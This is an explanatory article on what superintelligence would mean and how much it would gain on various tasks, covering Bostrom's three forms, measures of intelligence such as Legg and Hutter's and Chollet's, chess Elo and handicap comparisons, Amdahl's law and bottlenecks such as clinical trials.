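# Superintelligence relative to human reasoning: what it would mean and which tasks would gain from it

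## What superintelligence means and what is in dispute

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...", a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People now use the word almost entirely about artificial intelligence, though the definition doesn't require a machine.

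The phrase "virtually all domains" rules out systems that excel in only one, such as a program that beats everyone at the board game Go or one that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, excludes such systems for this reason. It also sets a higher bar than Bostrom did, requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts and not just individuals.

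Bostrom's wording has changed. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) compared superintelligence with "the best human brains" and explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community. He wrote that these are not intellects and that they do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014, his wording allowed for groups.

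Neither wording specifies how the mind is better or what its extra ability is useful for. The online essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* treats this as the biggest problem with Bostrom's 2014 book. It argues that the book gives hardly any space to what intelligence is and uses three different conceptions of it.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms. One of them, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind does, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his example of a brain emulation (a working software copy of a brain) running at ten thousand times the speed of the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis estimate is consistent with that speed, since four hours would give the emulation 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years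 without sleep.

A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. For example, a million copies of one competent researcher could divide up a literature that no person could read in a lifetime and pool what they find. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Collective superintelligence* says this superiority must extend across many very general domains, so an organisation that is superb only at running an airline would not qualify.

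A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala recounts Bostrom's comparison with animals, which cannot learn some skills however intensively people train them. A chimpanzee could not work through a geometry proof even with extra years, and neither could a thousand chimpanzees. A quality superintelligence would surpass humans in roughly the way humans surpass chimpanzees.

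*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares three forms of superintelligence to three ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Which improvement helps depends on the job. Someone who thinks ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one would. Bostrom adds that each form could eventually build the others, so all three can do the same things in the long run, though this doesn't tell us what a particular machine can do this year.

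The computer scientist Yorick Wilks doubts that speed belongs on the list. In a lecture, Wilks (2019) argued that recognising patterns takes a large memory with good indexing, and that enough machines in parallel can always provide raw speed, so it is hard to tie speed itself to any advance in a program's intelligence. This is a fair point about the word "intelligence", since a student who takes a month to find a proof ends up with the same proof as one who finds it sooner. But speed still matters to anyone who is waiting for the proof or wants ten thousand of them, whether or not it counts as intelligence.

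### Six ways to exceed a person

For asking which tasks would gain, three forms are too coarse. Suppose a hospital has a patient with puzzling symptoms and a machine that reasons as well as its best doctor. The machine could then go beyond the doctor in six respects:

1. speed: it reaches the doctor's conclusion in a second instead of an hour;
2. copies: it examines ten thousand other patients at the same moment;
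3. length of consideration: it gives this one patient the equivalent of a year's thought;
4. variables held in mind: it weighs four hundred test results together, where the doctor picks out five or six;
5. subjects known: it knows toxicology, tropical medicine and the history of lead plumbing as well as it knows internal medicine;
6. kind of thought: it uses a concept of disease that no doctor has, and that perhaps no doctor could learn.

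Most of these advantages follow from how computers work. A programmer can speed a program up, enlarge its working memory, or copy it with everything it has learned. Genewein and colleagues point out that such advantages keep growing as computing power grows, while brains stay as they are. Today's language models already take in several books in seconds. The possibility of a new kind of thought is much less certain. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates the book, Bostrom (2009) guessed that better architectures and learning methods might matter more than processing power and memory, but conceded that they are harder to predict.

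### Ceiling, headroom and irreducible error

On some tasks, better reasoning improves the result only up to a point. A task's ceiling is the best result that any reasoner could reach with the information and means available. The human baseline is the human performance chosen for comparison, whether that of a typical person, the best expert or an organisation with its tools. Headroom is the gap between the human baseline and the ceiling.

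Take an event that happens 70% of the time, where nothing anyone can find out beforehand separates the occasions when it happens from the occasions when it does not. A forecaster who predicts the event on a fraction *q* of occasions will be right with probability

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*.

This grows with *q*, so the best policy is to predict the event every time (*q* = 1), which is right 70% of the time. No mind can do better, no matter how fast it is or how many copies of it are running. The other 30% is irreducible error, which remains even for a perfect reasoner because the available information does not settle the answer.

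A person who predicts the event on 70% of occasions, because that is how often it occurs, is right only 58% of the time. Always predicting the event would raise the score by 12 points, to 70%. A superintelligence could do no better than a person who follows this simple rule.

The limit on how accurate a forecast can be depends on the information available. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use "irreducible error" for error that comes from chance in the thing being predicted. A missing fact harms a forecast in the same way, but somebody may be able to find it. If two diseases look alike on every existing test, no amount of reasoning about the results will tell them apart, but a new blood test might. A better mind can help by working out which test to invent, though it still has to wait for the laboratory work.

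In a World Bank presentation, Narayanan sorts the limits on human ability into three kinds: computation, as in chess; limits intrinsic to the task, as in writing; and missing knowledge, as in medical research. He thinks most tasks are not like chess. If he is right, thinking harder or faster than people do would improve greatly on human performance in a few tasks and modestly in the rest.

Sotala considers a related argument that, past some point, the world's unpredictability makes each further gain in foresight require exponentially more effort. He accepts that the limits are real but denies that they show humans are anywhere near them. His logic is plainly right. The 70% ceiling in the example above is the same for the clerk and for the person at 58%, so knowing the ceiling doesn't tell us who has reached it, and we have to measure performance on each task to find out.

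A narrow gap can still be important. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, since human groups have repeatedly used fairly small leads in science, technology or planning to great effect. This claim is about results, however, which depend on more than the quality of the answer.

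### A better answer and a better outcome

A machine may correctly diagnose a disease that every doctor has missed, but the better diagnosis will not improve the patient's outcome if no drug exists for that disease.

Genewein and colleagues list several limits on what a superintelligence could do. Experiments on living bodies, economies or the weather run in real time unless someone can simulate them precisely enough. Building things takes time, energy and materials. They caution that it is hard to tell from such general limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

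Narayanan and Kapoor go further in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that the focus should be on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have knowledge and tools their ancestors lacked. An essay on the EA Forum, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, makes the same point about individuals, arguing that "the physicists are not running the world" and that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent.

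Bostrom drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. In 2009, Bostrom wrote that every invention and theory had to pass through a human mind, so brain power is arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. Tools explain why we are stronger than our ancestors, but it took many people thousands of years to think of them, so the two readings are closer than they look. The example of the physicists is weaker evidence than it seems, because it only compares people with other people. Humans do run the world, while chimpanzees, which are less intelligent, do not.

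Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Bostrom's 2014 definition refers to "cognitive performance", which one could assess from answers alone. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which makes outcomes part of the definition. A machine that gives brilliant answers but has no means of acting on them would rate highly under Bostrom's definition and poorly under Legg and Hutter's.

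### The dispute in 2026

The gap between answers and outcomes became real in 2026, when AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Just after an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, the economist Noah Smith asked in his newsletter Noahpinion why so little else had changed. Data centres were booming and most people used AI daily, but they still commuted, sat in front of a computer and collected a paycheck. AI had not significantly disrupted employment, and productivity growth was decent but not exceptional. Smith quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who thinks superintelligence has already arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental".

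The puzzle remains even if superintelligence has not arrived. Smith himself calls the abilities of current systems spiky, and a spiky system does not exceed humans in virtually all domains, let alone outperform large groups of experts in them. But if brain power is the main constraint on progress, machines that beat the best mathematicians should still have eased that constraint noticeably.

One explanation is bottlenecks, steps that limit the whole process because more thinking does not shorten them. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith also quotes, blames governance and other frictions. A model may propose a drug in an afternoon, but the trial in patients will take as long as before. More generally, Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a long causal chain connects increases in AI capability to effects on society, and that benefits come only once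 people deploy the technology.

A more radical explanation is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. The AI researcher François Chollet conjectures that intelligence has an optimal bound, and that smart humans are not very far below it. Sosin argues that we know only scattered facts about the world, and that reasoning fills the gaps between them. In coding, mathematics and most administrative work, what lies in the gaps follows smoothly from the known facts and answers are easy to check, so a better reasoner gets very far. Most of what matters in life involves complex systems where neither is true, and there a better reasoner soon needs new facts, which reasoning does not supply. This would explain both parts of Smith's observation, the major advances in mathematics and the lack of visible change elsewhere. Bottlenecks would also explain both, since a proof needs no clinical trial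 or planning permission.

It may also be early. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that adoption, unlike invention, depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models. He cited the internet, which took decades to spread through most knowledge work. By his account, its effect on productivity was small even then, which gives some reason to doubt that a boom will follow this time.

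Falling costs are another reason to wait. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. Almost anyone could then afford tasks that only a few laboratories can afford now, even if the models never got any smarter.

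National figures for jobs and output cannot show which of these explanations is right, since all three predict little change at first. Their later predictions differ. If the gains just need more time, output should keep rising for years with the models we already have, as people rearrange their work around them. If intelligence has diminishing returns, a much smarter model should add little on most tasks, even for an organisation that can act on its advice the same day. If bottlenecks are to blame, the smarter model should add little until somebody shortens the trial or speeds up the permit, and a great deal after that. The right explanation could easily differ between tasks.

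Smith takes diminishing returns seriously but still expects large gains, because he thinks they could come from sources other than cleverness. Data centre owners can add machine workers whenever they like, which nobody can do with people. Machines could also gather the small tricks that make a factory good at what it does. Smith's example is the German firm Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking hardly anyone can match and whose know-how is so scattered among employees that none of them could write it down. His most speculative suggestion is that machines could exploit "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp or pass on. In the terms used above, these are gains from copies and from the number of variables held in mind, and they would still be possible even if Chollet were right about individual reasoners. The evidence for cloud laws is thin so far. Smith's one worked case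 is human language, which people tried for decades to reduce to simple rules without success, and which language models now handle fluently. We can only guess whether economies, politics or plasma behave the same way.

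## How to measure a machine against human reasoning

Finding out whether a machine reasons better than people requires measuring both on the same scale, and researchers have never agreed on one. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, recalls that the psychologist Edwin Boring settled in 1923 for "intelligence is what the tests test". Legg and Hutter later collected about seventy expert definitions, no two of which quite matched.

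IQ only compares people with one another, so it is a poor measure of a machine that reasons far better than any of them. On the usual American scale, the average is 100 and a standard deviation is 15 points, so a machine with an IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average person. There is nobody near that level to compare it with, and nobody could work out from the number what the machine can do.

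### Reward across all computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale that doesn't refer to people. They imagine an environment that repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, and an agent that replies each time with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

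An agent's score adds up how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and Σ adds up the results over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
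- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1/1,024 as much as one that takes 10.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but anyone who answered 58 in an intelligence test would lose the mark.

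The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. It ranks below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and picks the best one 90% of the time. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It formally defines a ceiling on average performance across all environments, but not on performance at any one task.

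Nobody can compute the score exactly, because finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never reach it.

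A rough approximation might be good enough if the weights were right, but there are good reasons to doubt them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. One hundred bits is about thirteen letters of ordinary text, which is too short to describe the rules of chess, a hospital or a stock market, so the measure gives almost no weight to the tasks people argue about. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

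The weights also depend on the programming language, since a description that is short in one language may be long in another. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a language that gives 99.9% of the total weight to a single environment, where the agent's first action brings either the maximum reward forever or nothing. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move. With similar constructions, they can put an agent that does nothing close to the top and AIXI close to the bottom. They consider such languages unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

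Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would do, but they suspect that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. More recently, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues proposed a similar test in *SuperARC*, which asks AI models to compress and predict increasingly complex patterns instead of answering human-centred questions. A test like this can rank machines without reference to people, but humans still have to take it before anyone can tell whether a machine is superhuman.

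### Efficiency in learning

Chollet thinks that an absolute scale is the wrong goal. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills over some chosen range of tasks. Roughly, his formula takes the skill a system reaches on each task, multiplies it by how far the task departs from what the system practised, and divides by the information it needed to get there:

(skill × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

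It then averages the result over the tasks, giving more weight to those that matter more.

Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game and end up playing equally well, one after 20 hands and the other after 2,000. An ordinary test would give them the same mark, but Chollet would call the first player far more intelligent. His reason is that developers can raise a program's skill at a known task almost without limit by giving it more training data, and its score then shows very little about how it would cope with something new.

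*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion reduces to it. The distinction matters for judging what a superintelligence would be good for, because some tasks depend on efficient learning much more than others. It is vital when studying a new disease with only twelve known patients. It hardly matters in chess, where a machine can play millions of practice games against itself overnight and may become unbeatable even if it learns slowly from each one.

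Chollet conjectures that humans are close to an upper bound on intelligence in this sense. In a March 2026 post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he wrote that intelligence is a conversion ratio, and he compared raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Once a ball is nearly spherical, further polishing makes little difference. He grants that machines will have advantages in speed, memory and recall, but he counts these separately from intelligence and thinks people can get most of them from external tools.

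A bound on efficiency limits the possible gain. A learner that extracts 80% of what can be learned from its experience can improve by at most a quarter, while one that extracts 1% could improve a hundredfold. We can't tell from the bound alone which of the two a human resembles.

Towell treats people's scores on ARC as evidence for Chollet's view. ARC is a set of puzzles, devised by Chollet, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Humans score about 85%, and AI systems did much worse for years, until an OpenAI model matched the human figure on the original puzzles in December 2024. The human score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Chollet designed the puzzles around ideas that people grasp from early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. People should do well on them even if they are far from the optimum on other tasks.

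Towell still thinks the conclusion is wrong, citing the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. On this argument, human intelligence can be close to optimal only for the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including countless ones with no pattern, and the real world isn't like that.

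Specific failures are better evidence, and Chollet himself has collected some. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than the trivial rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes into a flat space easily, into a three-dimensional one with difficulty, and into a four-dimensional one hardly at all. Towell adds protein folding, where thousands of parts affect one another at once and people made slow progress for decades even with supercomputers. A notebook can store all the parts, but a person can still think about only a few at a time.

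Chollet can accept all this, since he has always held that human intelligence is specialised. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also question whether humans are general, and recommend that AI researchers embrace specialisation. But if people are close to optimal only on the tasks that suit them, there could be much room for improvement on other tasks, including some important ones. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) calls it anthropocentric to expect AI to plateau near the human level. This is a little unfair to Chollet, who gives a reason for expecting a plateau, but he hasn't measured how far below that plateau humans are.

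### One scale or many

Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's both produce a single number. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any such number is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and there is no correct way to sort them into types or decide how much each type counts. They write that for any formula that scores a machine at 3.56, an equally plausible formula will give a very different score.

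Suppose that a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 40 at handling objects, while a person scores 60 and 90. If mathematics has a weight *w* and handling objects has the rest, the machine comes out ahead when

95*w* + 40(1 − *w*) > 60*w* + 90(1 − *w*),

which is true when *w* is above about 0.59. Someone who gives mathematics 60% of the weight will conclude that the machine is smarter, and someone who gives it 50% will conclude the opposite.

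This problem is less severe among people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so different weightings produce similar rankings. Machines don't follow that pattern. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests and still fail at things most people find easy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this mixture of superhuman ability and surprising incompetence, which sometimes appears within a single subject, "strange intelligence".

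Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is software that recognises images. Researchers can make a usually reliable program mistake one object for another by changing a picture in ways that no person would notice. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the program understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments suggesting that it is responding consistently to features that people can't see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone, though nobody treats them as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, an excellent result on one test isn't evidence of broad ability.

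The argument is convincing against rankings of systems with mixed strengths, which all current systems have, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence. If a later machine scores 99 in mathematics and 92 at handling objects, it is ahead of the person whatever the weights are. Bostrom's definition requires roughly this, a large lead in virtually every domain of interest, so it doesn't need a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that the concept makes sense but expect that people will keep some advantages as long as their architecture differs from a machine's.

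### Which humans to compare with

Even on a single task, whether a machine reasons better than humans depends on which humans it is compared with. In a village without a doctor, the human baseline for diagnosis is a relative with no medical training, so a machine as good as a mediocre doctor would be a large improvement. The same machine would be useless or harmful in a teaching hospital, where the baseline is a team of specialists with scanners and a laboratory.

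Narayanan and Kapoor favour a demanding baseline. In their Knight Institute essay, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, particularly if those people work in teams with simple automated tools. A machine could beat every individual forecaster without refuting this prediction. The baseline makes sense because people have always used tools and worked together, and an employer choosing between a machine and a department will compare the machine with the whole department.

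The tools need to be simple, however, because if they can include the machine itself, the baseline rises whenever the machine improves, and the machine can never beat it unless the human partner makes the machine's results worse. This has happened in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult chess programs. According to a post in *ELO rating*, a thread on the chess site Lichess, the world championship final that started in 2022 produced 126 draws and no decisive games. The best chess program has no visible advantage over these players, although it would win almost every game against them if they played without computers. The draws are evidence of the programs' strength, but very little evidence of how much the people contribute.

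### When the same gap looks small or large

Suppose a machine answers 99% of questions correctly and an expert answers 95%. The machine's score is only four points higher, but it makes 80% fewer errors. Which figure matters depends on how much harm errors do. If someone checks every answer anyway, the gain may be only four points. If a job takes 50 steps and a single error ruins it, the machine will finish about 61% of such jobs (0.99⁵⁰) and the expert about 8% (0.95⁵⁰), assuming that errors are independent.

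Chess allows a more precise comparison, because players have numerical ratings and strong programs have existed for decades. The Elo rating system predicts a player's average score from the difference *D* between the two players' ratings, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point rating lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to 0.91.

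The best human chess players have ratings of a little over 2,800. Stockfish, a chess program, has a rating of about 3,550, according to the figures in titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, an account of an amateur's games against it. The gap of around 700 points gives Stockfish an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−700/400)), or 98.3%. In a match of 100 games, the world's best player could expect to draw three or four and lose the rest.

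This figure is uncertain because human ratings come from games between humans, program ratings come mostly from games between programs, and few games connect the two groups. The formula uses only differences in rating, so adding 200 points to every program's rating would not change its predictions for games between programs. A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish Handicap Matches* argues that programs with high ratings are overrated relative to people. If their ratings are 200 points too high, the true gap is 500 and the program's expected score is 94.7%. The human would then score about 5.3 points in 100 games instead of 1.7.

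Before Elo ratings, chess players judged strength by the handicap someone would need against the best players, as ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* recounts. The same method can measure the gap between humans and machines. When computers first overtook the human champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put the human back ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the machines' lead at about 2.4 pawns today and notes that its growth has slowed only a little. Top human play must therefore be at least 2.4 pawns short of perfect.

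The two methods agree fairly well. A reply in Blass's forum thread *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat top humans?* cites estimates that giving up two pawns is equivalent to losing about 500 rating points, and giving up a knight about 800. Players usually count a knight as three pawns, so by interpolation a gap of 700 points corresponds to about 2.7 pawns.

By the same counting, each side starts with pieces worth 39 pawns. The machine's lead is worth about 6% of that total, yet it is enough to win 98% of the points, because a small advantage in the quality of each move accumulates over a chess game until it decides the result. The same would happen in a long negotiation or a war. But in a job made up of separate small decisions, slightly better choices would add up to only a slightly better total.

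Programs have won some handicap matches against grandmasters and lost others. In August 2015 the program Komodo played a six-game match against the grandmaster Petr Neuman, rated 2,464, after giving up two pawns. In 2020 Komodo gave up a knight against another grandmaster, David Smerdon, and lost 5–1. By the estimates above, Komodo should have been the favourite even without the knight, so the loss supports the suspicion that program ratings are too high, though six games is a small sample.

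Programs built for handicap games do much better. An ordinary program assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so when it starts with fewer pieces it passes up tricks that would work on a person. A version of the program Leela, trained against a model of strong human players, starts without its queen and has ratings of about 2,000 to 2,900 on Lichess, depending on how much time the players have. Lichess ratings are not comparable with official ones, but these are far higher than the figure of 2.4 pawns would suggest. The size of the machine's lead depends on whether it is designed to play perfect chess or to beat a human.

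### Whether the human range is narrow or wide

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that the gap between a dull person and a clever one looks large only from a human point of view, because their brains are nearly identical compared with the variety of minds that could exist. On this view, a machine that improves steadily will seem stupid for a long time and then move through the whole human range very quickly.

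Human skill at chess varies widely. The amateur in titotal's experiment had a rating of about 1,100, some 1,700 points below the best humans, who are about 700 below Stockfish. The amateur won about 2% of the games with an extra rook and around half with two extra bishops, which are worth about six pawns. If six pawns make up for the amateur's weakness and 2.4 make up for a champion's, then the handicaps also put more than half of the distance from the amateur to the machine within the human range. A program first beat a person in tournament play in 1967, and it took another thirty years for one to beat the world champion.

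In mental arithmetic, by contrast, the human range is a tiny part of the scale, as Bostrom's argument predicts. A champion may multiply two large numbers a hundred times faster than an ordinary person, but a cheap computer does millions of such sums in the time the champion needs for one. Similar brains can produce very different results in tasks that depend on training and accumulated knowledge, such as chess, but their results are much closer when the brain's hardware sets the limit.

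The spread between people is therefore an ambiguous clue to how much better than people it is possible to be at a task. If the best people are far better than the average and still improving, as chess players were for centuries, the ceiling is probably higher still. If everyone performs about equally well, either the task has a low ceiling, as in noughts and crosses, where nearly every adult can force a draw, or human brains share the same limit, as in multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally, which nearly every adult does very badly.

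## Thinking faster

Computers could think faster than brains because they have much faster parts. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares transistors, which can switch on and off billions of times a second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire about a hundred times a second. If the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a chip that switches a billion times a second could do that work a million times a second, 10,000 times as fast as the neuron.

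Signals also travel faster in machines. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres a second, and optical cables at about 200 million. In the 1.5 milliseconds a nerve signal takes to cross a brain, light in a cable travels 300 kilometres. The parts of a machine spread across several buildings could therefore exchange signals faster than the two sides of a brain.

The supplement offers its figure as an illustration and acknowledges that nobody knows how many transistors it takes to reproduce a neuron's "decision" to fire. Existing systems fall well short of that figure. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that they work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. He thought the speedup from better chips and the slowdown from larger models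 had roughly cancelled out.

The brain emulation in Bostrom's example thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, so it could do about 14 months of thinking in an hour. That would let it plan the response to a cyberattack as carefully as a government plans a budget. But it would also wait the equivalent of 14 months for a program that takes an hour to run, and 190 years for a cell culture that takes a week to grow. It would make the same mistakes as a person, but sooner, unless it used some of the extra time to think for longer.

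### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a program speeds up when only part of it can run faster. His reasoning applies to any process that mixes thinking with other steps.

Suppose a process takes one unit of time. Thinking takes a share *p* of it, and everything else takes 1 − *p*. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, it takes only *p*/*s*, while the rest takes as long as before. The process now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so the whole has become faster by a factor of

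1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the factor approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) without ever exceeding it.

If a drug programme lasts ten years and two of those are spent thinking, *p* is 0.2. Thinking ten times faster would cut the two years to about ten weeks and the programme to 8.2 years. Thinking 10,000 times faster would cut the two years to under two hours, but the programme would still take eight years. Even if thinking took no time, the programme would be only 1.25 times faster. By contrast, a process that is 90% thinking can become up to 10 times faster.

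| Share of thinking | Thinking 10× faster | Thinking 100× faster | Thinking 10,000× faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22× | 1.25× | 1.25× | 1.25× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10.0× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 99× | 100× |

In the drug programme, thinking ten times faster than a person brings nearly all of the possible gain. Going from 100 to 10,000 times human speed adds very little there, but it makes a large difference to a process that is 99% thinking.

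The formula holds only if the other steps take the same amount of time. If someone halved the eight years of other work, the programme could take as little as four years. That would make it 2.5 times as fast, which faster thinking alone could not achieve. The overall gain therefore depends heavily on whether a machine can also shorten the other steps.

### Amodei's five limits

Amodei thinks that it can, up to a point. He suggests treating intelligence as economists treat labour or capital, and asking how much an extra unit of it adds when other things are scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent machine in the same way:

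1. Speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
2. Need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
3. Intrinsic complexity: in a chaotic system, even an enormous increase in computing power lets us predict only slightly further ahead.
4. Human constraints: laws, habits and governments slow many things down. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work.
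5. Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

He regards the laws of physics as absolute limits, but he expects intelligence to find ways around many of the others over time. A machine might replace a slow animal test with a faster one on cells, design an instrument to collect missing data, or help reform the rules for clinical trials. It might also choose better experiments, using the results of the first round to decide what to test in the second.

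For example, suppose that one of 16 genes causes a defect, and a laboratory can run only one month-long experiment at a time. Switching off one gene per experiment could take 15 months. Switching off half of the remaining candidates each time takes four, because 16 candidates become eight, then four, two and one. A person could think of this plan at ordinary speed. But four experiments is also the minimum if each gives only a yes or a no, because such an answer can't be relied on to rule out more than half of the candidates. A superintelligence would need four months too, unless it invented a more informative experiment.

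Amodei's main evidence that ideas are scarce in biology is that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some also came late, such as CRISPR gene editing. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. From this he guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments would still have to be done one after another.

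The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because biologists spent some of the 25 years waiting for data that cleverer biologists would also have needed. They worked out what these odd stretches of bacterial DNA were for only in 2005, when they could match them to the DNA of known viruses.

Others find Amodei too cautious. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. This is a reasonable objection to treating them as permanent, but not a reason to expect a solution within any particular number of years.

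Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a very large study can reliably detect a benefit that small. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. The vaccines worked very well, but they were unusually easy to test because so many people were catching COVID that the trials quickly had enough cases to compare.

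### Drug development

Recent drugs allow a partial test of both sides. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a mid-stage trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. According to IntuitionLabs (2026), a technology vendor, the first patient in the final-stage trial received a dose on 9 September 2026. That trial is to have 320 patients. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, citing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives one to four years as the usual length of this stage. Faster thinking can't shorten it much, because researchers have to wait to see how the patients' lungs change.

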